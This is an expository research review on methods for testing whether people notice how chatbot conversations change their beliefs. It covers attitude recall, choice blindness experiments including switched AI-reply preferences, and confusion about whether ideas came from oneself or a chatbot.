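Wolfe and Williams suggest that people do not monitor their beliefs as they change, and later rebuild the old belief from whatever comes to mind most easily. After reading a long text, that is mostly the text and the belief they have just formed. The students probably knew little about research on spanking, and some may have made up their first answer on the spot, which would leave them little to remember. The researchers asked for the present belief just before the old one, but this probably did not cause the error. When Wolfe, Williams and colleagues varied the order of the two questions in later research, it made no difference to either answer.

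The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people infer their past attitude from their present one and their beliefs about whether such attitudes change. If they assume the attitude is stable, they will conclude that they always held it. Wolfe and Williams regard this as compatible with their own explanation, but Ross's theory also predicts that people who expect to have changed will make the opposite mistake and remember their old view as further from the new one than it was. Someone who thinks that chatbots are powerful persuaders might recall 20 instead of 30. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants, after the conversation, that such conversations usually change people's minds.

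Participants may also be saving face. A woman might remember that she answered 30 but say 45 because she doesn't want to seem fickle or easily led by a machine. The index would then measure her embarrassment, not a failure to notice that her view had changed. Goethals and Reckman warned students that they could check the answers, which should have discouraged this, but the students' errors were still large. Paying people for accurate recall would be a stronger test. If the errors shrank, some participants had been hiding what they remembered or had not tried hard to remember it. If they didn't, the memories are probably wrong.

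### Choosing the delay, the scale and the filler questions

In all three experiments, the long delay came before the persuasion, and participants recalled their first answer soon after being persuaded. This is better than waiting months after the persuasion, when the change in view may have faded. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect was gone after five to ten months, which would leave very little change to divide by. The delay beforehand matters because someone who gives her first rating minutes before a chat may simply remember the number. But that delay can also be too long. Goethals and Reckman's control students still remembered their answers well one to two weeks later, so a delay of that length seems reasonable.

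Goethals and Reckman used a different form of scale after the discussion, which made it harder for students to repeat their earlier mark, but the index needs all three numbers on the same scale. A 0-to-100 scale is a good compromise because it can register small movements and few people will remember their exact number a week later.

Filler questions make the first answer less memorable and help hide what the study is about. Goethals and Reckman included 29 other issues, and Wolfe and Williams put their question in a survey that also served unrelated experiments. *The AI's Poker Face*, which was about feminism, added two filler questions on social media and climate change.

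The researcher also has to avoid reminding people of their first answer. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), which tested whether chatbots can correct mistaken beliefs about money, showed participants the rating they had just given and asked them to explain it before the chat began. That is a sensible way to start a conversation about someone's belief, but it would spoil a test of recall. Asking people to write down their reasons beforehand, which helps to establish where an idea came from, probably makes their first view easier to remember as well. A study that needs both could ask only a random half of the participants for their reasons. (Telling people that they gave an answer they never gave is a different test, and the next section covers it.)

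### What AI studies have asked

Most studies of AI persuasion already record people's views before and after a conversation, so researchers could easily add a question asking people to recall their first answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that include this question are very hard to find, so we don't know whether people remember their earlier views better or worse after talking with an AI than after having a discussion or reading a text.

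Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study, *Beyond One-Way Influence*, with 266 people. Most debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that began by arguing against their view, and the rest read an opposing statement. On a five-point scale, participants' views moved by an average of 0.87 points with a standard chatbot, 0.93 with one that knew their personal details, and 0.75 with the statement. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbots' positions moved more, by about 1.2 and 1.5 points, mostly toward the participants' views.

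Participants then judged how similar the chatbot's position had been to theirs at the beginning and end. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people perceived the gap closing by much less than it did. But they measured the actual gap on a five-point scale of agreement and the perceived gap on a nine-point scale of similarity. As a share of each scale's range, the gap with the standard chatbot closed by about 44%, and people perceived it closing by about 29%. People still underestimated the change, though less dramatically, and the result concerns whether they notice a chatbot giving way to them.

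The questionnaire asked participants how much their own opinion had changed, but the analysis of what they noticed covers only the chatbot. Their answers would have revealed little anyway, because the conversations hardly moved their opinions more than the statement did. Ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness can't replace those answers, because in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) such ratings differed substantially from how far people's opinions had moved.

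Some AI studies let participants comment in free text on how their views changed. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used personalized AI scenarios to make policy risks feel closer, has a category for comments that the task strengthened an existing belief, such as "it just reinforced what I believed", and treats them as a sign of a settled attitude. Many of these participants may be right, but Goethals and Reckman's students said much the same after changing sides on busing, so a researcher should compare each comment with the person's first rating before believing it.

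## Testing whether people notice a switched answer

In a choice blindness test, the experimenter shows people a false record of an answer they gave earlier and checks whether they object, whereas in a recall test they have to report the answer themselves. The experimenter doesn't warn participants that the record may be wrong, so they have to notice the mismatch and then decide to mention it. The main dispute about choice blindness experiments is over how many people notice the mismatch but don't mention it.

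### From faces to votes

In the face experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then took the chosen photograph from the experimenter and explained their choice. The experimenter used the card trick three times per participant to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People objected at once to only 13% of these switches (the 26% given earlier also counts people who said afterwards that they had noticed). In the other cases, they explained choices they had not made, saying for instance that they had picked the woman because she smiled or had dark hair. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society (BPS), these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as the explanations of real choices.

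Few people care which stranger's face they preferred, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were on two pages attached to a clipboard. A paper slip on the first page carried some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When a participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and stayed there. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were unchanged, but some of the statements beside them were now reversed. A 9 for forbidding large-scale government surveillance of email was now a 9 for permitting it. The experimenter asked her to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and summed up each answer ("So you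 do agree that...?") before discussing her reasons.

About half of the participants rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues such as surveillance. Participants corrected 34% of the reversed principles on the spot, or 44% counting suspicions they mentioned at the debriefing. For topical issues the figures were 49% and 50%. In all, 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand. People caught more reversals when their views were extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings of 1 or 9. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

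Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method on the streets of Malmö and Lund late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Each participant marked a voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing coalition. The participant then marked agreement with 12 statements that divided the coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". While watching, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side. When the participant handed back the form, the experimenter used a notebook to press this sheet over the original, where glue held it. The participant explained some of the answers, and the two of them added up which coalition the answers favoured. The participant then explained the total and marked a voting intention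 again. The experimenters switched the answers of 113 people, while 47 others discussed their unaltered answers.

The experimenters altered 6.8 answers per person on average and asked about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. They corrected so few that for 92% of participants the total still contradicted their original position, and all of these people accepted the total as their own. Their acceptance is less surprising than it seems, since anyone who accepts the individual answers can see that they add up to the total.

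The change in voting intention was more striking, at 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in the comparison group. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but this figure includes 12% who were undecided before and after, and 6% who began undecided and then picked a side. Only 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

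### Whether the change lasts

A 2018 experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether changes in attitude last. Participants saw false versions of their answers to political questions and accepted about half of them as their own. Some only acknowledged the answers, while others explained them. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) report in *Depolarizing American voters* that participants' attitudes shifted towards the false answers they had accepted. The shift was still present a week later and was larger among people who had given reasons. Asking people to explain a view may therefore help to establish it, and the same could happen when researchers ask someone to explain a view she has just taken from a chatbot.

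But accepting false answers about particular issues doesn't always change how people intend to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish experiment for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, three trained magicians switched the answers of 56 people, who noticed something wrong with 40% of the switched answers they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. At the Swedish rate of 10%, about six of the 56 would have changed sides. Participants explained that they felt too strongly about the other party, or that the questions hadn't covered what mattered to them.

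Rieznik and colleagues repeated the test on a website, where 3,106 people completed it. The website showed each participant four earlier answers and, in the treatment group, moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Participants did not correct 55% of the switched answers. Afterwards, 5% of the treatment group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

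Strandberg and colleagues found something similar among American voters in 2016. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, and the researchers moved some of their answers towards the middle of the scale. In the version on paper, 94% of people then gave reasons for a total score that made them look open-minded, but their judgements of the candidates' competence did not change. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a switch can alter someone's view of the issue it concerns, but the evidence that it alters broader loyalties comes mainly from the Swedish study.

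### Switching preferences between AI replies

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice a switched answer when they compare replies written by AI. Developers use such comparisons to train language models, on the assumption that people know which reply they prefer. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of replies and chose the better reply in each pair. For 10 of the pairs, they then wrote their reasons on a page that showed only one reply. Four of those pages showed the rejected reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

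In one case, a participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the rejected reply as this one did, while 34.5% drew on the reply originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to place. Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign that people remembered their choice but couldn't identify the switch. They may instead have written their reasons from memory and hardly looked at the page, in which case they hadn't accepted a false record of their choice because they hadn't read it.

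Many participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI raters Wu used to code the explanations counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not selected that reply. Wu doesn't report how often people said this about replies they had actually selected. Nine people who hadn't pointed out any switches described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that whether people fail to notice a switch or notice and say nothing doesn't matter for training a model, because the developer records the same wrong preference. However, the distinction is very important when testing self-knowledge.

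### Adding a switch to a persuasion study

Researchers could add a switch to the rent-cap study after the second set of ratings. A page headed "Your answers before the conversation" would show each participant her earlier ratings of several policies, with an edit button beside each. The researchers would ask her to explain a few of them. Suppose a woman rated the cap at 30 before talking with the chatbot and at 60 afterwards. Chance would decide which of these records she sees:

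| Recorded first answer | How it differs from the truth | What her response could show |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | It is accurate | If she objects, it is a false alarm |
| 45 | 15 points closer to her present view | If she accepts it, she may be working out her old view from her new one |
| 15 | 15 points further from her present view | If she accepts it, she may trust whatever the record says |

A comparison group would talk with the chatbot about something unrelated and see records altered by the same amounts in the same directions. If people who discussed the cap accepted the 45 more often than the comparison group did, but accepted the 15 no more often, the conversation would probably have made one kind of false record more believable.

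The test measures whether people accept a false record of their own view, not whether they are aware of the AI's influence. The woman might accept 45 as her first answer and still know that the chatbot's eviction figures had impressed her. Or she might immediately correct the record to 30 and insist that she had reached 60 by her own reasoning. A researcher who reports only how many people missed the switch therefore hasn't shown that the AI influenced them without their knowledge.

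The switch should come after all the attitude ratings, because a false record can itself change attitudes, and the researchers would confuse its effect with the chatbot's. It also shouldn't involve an issue on which the researchers test recall. A participant who has just tried to remember her first rating will spot a false one more easily, and if she sees the false record first, she may remember it instead of her real rating. The researchers should show her the true answers before she leaves, since the 2018 experiment suggests that an accepted switch can affect her views for at least a week.

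Most AI persuasion studies take place online, which may make switches easier to catch. In the American study, people corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed on paper and 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. A website can lose or garble an answer, but answers on paper don't normally change. The online participants also checked their answers silently instead of defending them aloud, and the instructions had told them to take a second look. But Wu's participants were online too and caught only 9%, so researchers should run a small pilot with their own material.

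### People who notice and say nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many participants who seem choice blind notice the switch but don't report it, which they call covert detection. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful photograph from each of 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer. On 16 trials they also had to explain their choice aloud. Before they explained it, the computer displayed a photograph for five seconds while a camera measured their pupil width. On eight of these 16 trials, the photograph was the one they had rejected.

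Participants reported 56% of the switches when explaining their choices. After the experiment, Grassi and colleagues told them about the switches and asked them to mark, on a sheet with all 30 pairs, the ones the computer had switched. They marked 84% of the switched pairs and only 3% of the others. Their average sensitivity, or d′, was 2.73, where 0 would mean they were guessing. Sensitivity measures how well people tell switched pairs from unswitched ones, separately from how readily they mark any pair. Participants later identified 83% of the switches they had not reported at the time.

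Ten of the 41 people reported no switches during the task, but later picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing the photographs on the screen. One participant reacted with surprise to the first two switches, then justified choices they had not made. People who reported some of their switches often said they had initially thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error.

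If these people knew they had invented their reasons, they were not confabulating, because confabulation is sincere. A fluent explanation of the wrong photograph therefore does not by itself show that someone was fooled.

Participants' pupils were wider when the computer showed a switched photograph, whether or not they reported the switch. The researchers take this as a sign of surprise. Pupil width distinguished switched from unswitched photographs 65.5% of the time, but it could not distinguish the switches that people reported from those they did not.

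The results were weaker in the second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. They reported 60% of the switches immediately but identified 43% afterwards, and they wrongly marked 9% of the unswitched pairs as switched. Their average d′ was 1.23. They identified 29% of the switches they had not reported immediately.

### How far the criticism reaches

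Neither the 83% nor the 29% is a direct count of the unreported switches that people noticed. People can notice a switch and forget it. In the second experiment, they later identified only 53% of the switches that they had themselves reported aloud. We can make a rough correction by assuming that people forget unreported switches as often as reported ones, and that they mark switches they never noticed as often as they mark unswitched pairs:

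share noticed = (29.4 − 8.7) / (52.7 − 8.7) = 47%

The same calculation for the colour photographs gives 96%. But the second assumption is probably wrong. A participant who looks at a pair of photographs after the debriefing may remember describing the harbour, see that she much prefers the mountain, and work out that the computer must have switched them. She would get credit for noticing a switch she had only just inferred. Both percentages are therefore probably too high. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have affected their results.

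Some of their evidence doesn't have this problem because it came before the disclosure. When the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special about the first experiment, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches. Some of these people had certainly noticed but reported nothing during the task, such as one who said afterward, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture".

The design also gave people an unusually good chance of noticing the switches. They looked at each photograph for five seconds before speaking, and half of the photographs they had to explain were the wrong ones. There were eight switches, so someone who blamed the first on a wrong key press could recognise a pattern by the third. Studies with one or two switches give people less reason to become suspicious. In the first experiment, only 24% of participants reported the first switch, though 76% identified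 it after they had seen seven more and knew what to look for.

The figures depend heavily on each study's set-up. A dash means the researchers did not count later reports separately for each switch.

| Study | What the researchers switched | Reported or corrected at once | At once or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, on cards | 13% | 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles, on paper | 34% | 44% |
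| Hall and colleagues | Topical moral issues, on paper | 49% | 50% |
| Hall and colleagues | Election issues, on paper | 22% | – |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Election issues, online | 45% | – |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Ratings of candidates, online | 41% | – |
| Wu | Preferences between AI replies, online | 9% | – |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on a computer | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on a computer | 60% | 72% |

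In the moral survey, the debriefing added few detections, although the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions and finally showed people how the trick worked. To make corrections easier, Hall and colleagues told participants that they would not judge or argue with their opinions. They thought it unlikely that people who seemed surprised by the trick had already noticed it. Johansson told the BPS that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out a fear of saying something odd. These points are reasonable, but an impression of surprise is weaker evidence than a scored test, and none of these studies gave people a sheet for marking the switched items.

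Covert detection also does not easily explain why attitudes change. A voter who knows that the form is wrong has little reason to move her voting intention towards it. She might do so at first to avoid an awkward conversation with the experimenter, but that would hardly explain a shift that lasts a week.

Grassi and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these suggest "no failure of detection", since people in their experiment with faces neither reported nor later identified 26% of the switches. They do show that researchers can't assume every unreported switch went unnoticed, at least in computer tasks like theirs. They accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks, where people might doubt their memory instead of blaming a machine. The percentage of unreported switches is best read as an upper limit on choice blindness, and the true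 figure may be far lower.

### Why a yes-or-no question is not enough

When people are asked afterwards, "Did you notice anything unusual?", their answers depend partly on response bias, a general readiness to give one answer over another, whatever the truth. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in more than 25,000 people. Inattentional blindness occurs when people busy with one task fail to report something else in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Someone who glimpsed the gorilla might say she noticed nothing unusual because she isn't sure what she saw, doubts that she could describe it, or worries that the experimenter will think she wasn't concentrating.

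In an experiment by Nartker and colleagues, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line also appeared for a fifth of a second. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. Participants were then told there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As a group, they had taken in more than they reported. This doesn't show that any particular person consciously saw the line, because some would have guessed correctly and some may have used information they weren't aware of.

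To measure the bias itself, the researchers put the same yes-or-no question to people who had seen nothing unusual. In the largest test of this kind, 71% of those who had seen an extra shape said yes, and so did about 7% of those who had not. The first figure is the hit rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. Together they give a standard measure of bias:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

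Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 71% becomes 0.55 and 7.3% (the false-alarm rate after a small statistical correction) becomes −1.45. The bias c is therefore 0.45. A c of 0 would mean no bias, and a positive c means people leaned towards "no". Misses were far more common than false alarms, even though people could tell the two situations apart quite well.

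On the Argentine website, people asked to change 45% of the switched answers and about 7% of the unswitched ones. The same formula gives a c of about 0.8, so they leaned heavily towards leaving an answer alone. Some of the 7% were probably real changes of mind rather than false alarms, and excluding them would make this tendency look stronger.

People who have already reported a switch may not mention it when asked an open question. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, 22 of the 23 participants had reported at least one switch aloud. But when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment, only 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned the switches. Perhaps the others thought the switches were a normal part of the task.

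After the researchers have explained the trick, the bias may go the other way, with people claiming to have noticed switches they missed. In both experiments, everyone who answered at that point said they had noticed the switches. Most had good reason to say so, but saying yes also let people who had missed the switches save face. Nisbett and Wilson found that people will accept an experimenter's suggestion that something influenced them, and they may accept the suggestion that they noticed a switch just as easily. Because every participant in these experiments was exposed to switches, nobody could give a false alarm by reporting switches that hadn't happened, so we can't tell how many people said yes merely to agree.

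### Wrong about the choice, or a new choice

Even when someone really has missed a switch, the mistake can be understood in two ways. Suppose a man rates the rent cap at 30, sees a form that says 70, and explains why he supports the cap. On the choice-error reading, he still opposes the cap and is wrong about his own choice. On the choice-change reading, the form has led him to support it. His reasons then express a view he really holds, and his only mistake is not noticing that the view is new.

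The philosopher Dominic Lopes interprets the face experiment as a change in preference, in which people come to prefer the face in front of them because they believe they chose it. Later behaviour gives some support to this reading. When people in a follow-up experiment chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. The shifts in political attitudes a week after a switch also suggest that people had adopted the new view, especially since those who had given reasons shifted more.

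The choice-change reading supports only what people say about their present views. A participant who says "I chose her because she smiled" is making a claim about the past that is false on either reading. The man with the altered form may be right that he supports the cap now, but he would be wrong to say that this is why he marked 70, because he marked 30.

People may also change their minds knowingly. Some participants in the experiments by Grassi and colleagues described a pair of photographs as too similar to choose between, went along with the one on the screen, and later identified the switch correctly. When two options are nearly equal, people may notice the switch but accept it because they don't mind which one they get.

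Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by asking the man for a new rating on a blank form a week later. If he again marks about 70, the switch has probably changed his view. If he marks 30, it has not, but we still don't know whether he had been mistaken about his answer or had noticed the switch and politely played along. The later identification test can help decide which.

The woman who thinks she has always supported the rent cap makes the kind of mistake that the choice-change reading describes. But the chatbot's arguments changed her view, whereas in a choice blindness experiment the false record does.

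### What to record

A tester should write down what people say or do when they first see the record, before asking any questions about it. An objection ("I didn't say that"), a silent correction and a hesitation are different responses. The people who classify them shouldn't know which records were false. One or two switches per person are enough for most purposes. If a tester uses more, they should report responses to the first switch separately, because later responses also reflect growing suspicion.

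Researchers should run the later identification test before they reveal whether they changed any of a participant's answers. They could tell everyone that some people saw an inaccurate record and others did not, then ask each person to mark any answers that look wrong. The test should include accurate records, and some participants should have seen no switches at all, so that researchers can measure how often people mark accurate answers as wrong. Without this false-alarm rate, a high rate of identification may only mean that people mark a lot of answers.

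Participants should also say how confident they are that each recorded answer is their own. On the Argentine website, 816 people left both of their switched answers unchanged, but 60% of them were less confident in both than in either of their unswitched answers. If the switches had made no difference, about 17% would have answered this way. Part of the gap may have arisen because the website moved the switched answers close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less sure. But among answers at similar positions on the scale, average confidence was still lower for switched answers (74 out of 100) than for unswitched ones (80).

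Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the participants might equally have had a conscious doubt too weak to make them change an answer. A test that recorded only corrections would have counted all 816 of them as having noticed nothing.

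## Testing whether people remember where an idea came from

A researcher can test whether the woman in the rent case can tell her own ideas from the chatbot's by keeping the transcript, waiting a week, and then asking her whose idea each item on a list was. Her answers are easier to score than answers to a question about causes, because the transcript records who wrote what. But she can get an answer right without remembering, by guessing or by working out which source is more likely.

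### How people work out a source

People infer where an idea came from by the sights, sounds and mental effort they remember along with it. When these memories are faint, they have to rely on what seems plausible. The woman might reason that she knows a lot about renting, so the idea was probably hers.

Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error*, showed that the feeling of effort can mislead people about whether they solved a problem themselves. They told 26 students that they would take turns solving anagrams with a partner in the next room. Each anagram appeared for four seconds, followed by its solution. From time to time, a red dot appeared as a signal to squeeze a handgrip. In a surprise memory test later, students claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams if they had squeezed the grip during the problem and let go as the solution appeared, compared with between 2.8% and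 6.2% for the other patterns of squeezing. Solving a problem feels like effort followed by relief, and the students seem to have taken that feeling as a sign that they had solved the anagram. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect in later experiments, but the effect weakened when students paid attention to where the effort was coming from.

Someone who puzzles over a question, types it to a chatbot and sees the answer appear goes through much the same sequence, although Preston and Wegner did not study chatbots. A text conversation also removes many of the other clues to an idea's source. The chatbot has no face or voice, and its words appear on the same screen as the user's, often in the same typeface. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments in which perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all affected how often they took other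 people's answers for their own.

### Details that someone only suggested

In 1994 the psychologists Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane published five experiments on a related mistake. People watched slides of an event, then read details that had not been in the slides. When asked where each detail had come from, some said they remembered seeing it, even though they were free to say they had only read it. This mistake was more common when the details were included in questions about the event than when they appeared in a written account, perhaps because people pictured the event again to answer.

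Chatbots can mislead people in a similar way. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some of them then answered questions about it, a few of which included false details, such as the robbers arriving by car. In one group, a generative chatbot asked the questions and confirmed people's mistaken answers. Immediately afterward, this group showed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The number had not fallen a week later. However, someone who says the robbers came by car may be trusting the chatbot instead of remembering a car. Zaragoza and Lane's question is a better test of source memory because it lets people say they know about a detail but didn't see it.

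Confidence doesn't reliably separate true memories of a source from false ones. In *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* (2022), Sanders, Cowell and colleagues had students study words, each shown with a picture of a face or a scene. The students also practised recalling some of the words without the pictures, which strengthened their memory of the words but gave them no information about the pictures. This practice made them more confident about which picture had gone with those words, whether they were right or wrong. If the woman has repeated the eviction figures to three friends, she may feel sure where she got them only because she remembers the figures well.

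### Claiming other people's ideas

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is when people sincerely present someone else's idea as their own. The standard experiment is by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989). According to the *Wall Street Journal* page of SMU, Brown's university, people in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each person had given four answers per category. They then wrote down their own answers, and 75% included at least one that someone else in the group had given. When they tried to think of new answers, 71% gave one that someone else had already given, but only 8% repeated one of their own.

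The 75% counts anyone who made the error even once in 16 answers, so it makes the error sound more common than it was. Preston and Wegner put the usual rate at 3% to 9% of answers. If each answer had an 8% chance of being someone else's, about three-quarters of people would make the error at least once.

Some of these errors may not involve memory of the other person's answer. Someone who names football after another person has named it may just have thought of a common sport. In *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998), people read real members of some categories and invented members of others, then produced their own. They repeated the real ones more often than chance would predict, but they didn't repeat the invented ones. Many arguments about rent caps are common too, so a participant who offers one as her own may have known it before the chatbot raised it. This doubt is weaker when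 people are recalling their earlier answers. In *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, a simulation in which people merely guess whatever comes easily to mind could not reproduce the pattern of recall errors.

People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own if they have worked on it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Straight afterwards, the students wrote down three ways to improve some of the ideas, imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. On average, they wrongly included about 1.4 ideas they had improved for their own use, compared with 0.5 they had imagined and 0.3 they had left alone. The results were almost the same when they had improved an idea for an older person's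 use, so fitting the idea to their own lives probably doesn't explain the effect. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea leaves the same traces of mental work as inventing one. In earlier studies by the same research group, the effect persisted even when participants were offered money to avoid plagiarising.

In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The two studies also used different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the computer.

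Brown and Murphy's method asks people only for their own ideas, so it can detect when they claim someone else's idea but not when they give their own away. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) had people work in pairs and later recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People made both kinds of mistake, but they attributed their own ideas to their partner more often than the reverse. Both mistakes increased with delay. A study that counts only the chatbot ideas people claim as their own could therefore make them look self-serving when they are just confused about the source.

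### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested 184 people in the UK and the US on their memory of work they had done with a chatbot. Each person received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for each, using one to three keywords per idea. They had to think of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copy them from a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) next to the form for the other half. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between writing it themselves and copying it from the chatbot.

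About six days later, the participants saw the problems and their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new sentences. They had not known about the memory test, and fewer than 10% guessed its purpose when they returned. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

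| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

(The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.)

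Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when they had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea. They correctly credited the chatbot only 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Their odds of being right were about 0.6 to 1, which is 95% lower than the roughly 12 to 1 when they had supplied both the idea and the sentence. Compared with that baseline, the odds were 86% lower when the chatbot had written the sentence about a participant's own idea, and about 69% lower when it had supplied both. The odds of correctly remembering who wrote the sentence fell by 65% when only the idea came from the chatbot and by 63% when only the sentence did.

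Using the chatbot also made people less likely to recognise the work at all. They recognised about 98% of the sentences when they had done everything themselves, and 88% when the chatbot had done both parts. They also said they had worked on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had been given.

Participants' confidence fell by only five or six points when the chatbot was involved. In the two mixed conditions, their confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right about the idea's source. At the end, they overestimated how many of their answers had been correct, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

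The worst result agrees with what Perfect and Stark found, since writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea is similar to improving another student's use for a brick. But part of that result may come from how Zindulka and colleagues ran the test. They showed participants the sentence again but not the idea, so people had to work out what the idea had been and then where it had come from. They also scored answers by the participant's condition, so if someone had typed her own idea to the chatbot and pasted back a tidier version, they would have marked her wrong for calling the idea her own.

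The study also has no human baseline, because it compares working with a chatbot only to working alone. People who had copied half their ideas from a colleague might have been just as confused a week later. The researchers also chose problems that would not provoke strong opinions. People may remember more about who said what when a chatbot has argued with them about something they care about.

### Separating memory from guessing

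An accuracy score combines what people remember with how they guess. A multinomial model separates the two by setting out the steps that could lead to each answer and giving each step a probability. The simplest version covers ideas that a person recognises and assumes that she either remembers the source or guesses:

P(says AI | AI item) = d + (1 − d)g

P(says AI | own item) = (1 − d)g

Here d is the probability that she remembers the source (not the d′ used earlier for sensitivity), and g is the probability that she guesses "AI" when she doesn't remember. She can correctly say "AI" about a chatbot's idea by remembering or by guessing. She says "AI" about her own idea only if she has forgotten the source and guesses wrongly. Subtracting the second line from the first gives d, and dividing the second line by 1 − d gives g.

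Suppose that Ana and Ben each see equal numbers of their own ideas and the chatbot's.

| | Says "AI" about the chatbot's ideas | Says "AI" about own ideas | Accuracy | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.17 |

For Ben, d is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and g is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. Ana and Ben are both 70% accurate and remember equally often. When they have forgotten where an idea came from, Ana is as likely to credit the chatbot as herself, but Ben usually credits himself. He therefore claims half of the chatbot's ideas and credits it with only a tenth of his own. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss this bias toward claiming ideas.

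Under the model, people remember the source of their own ideas as often as the source of the chatbot's. That may well be false, since people generally remember what they produced better than what they read. Suppose Ben remembers the source of 80% of his own ideas and none of the chatbot's, and guesses evenly the rest of the time. He would still say "AI" about 50% of the chatbot's ideas and 10% of his own. The same answers therefore fit two different explanations, only one of which involves a bias.

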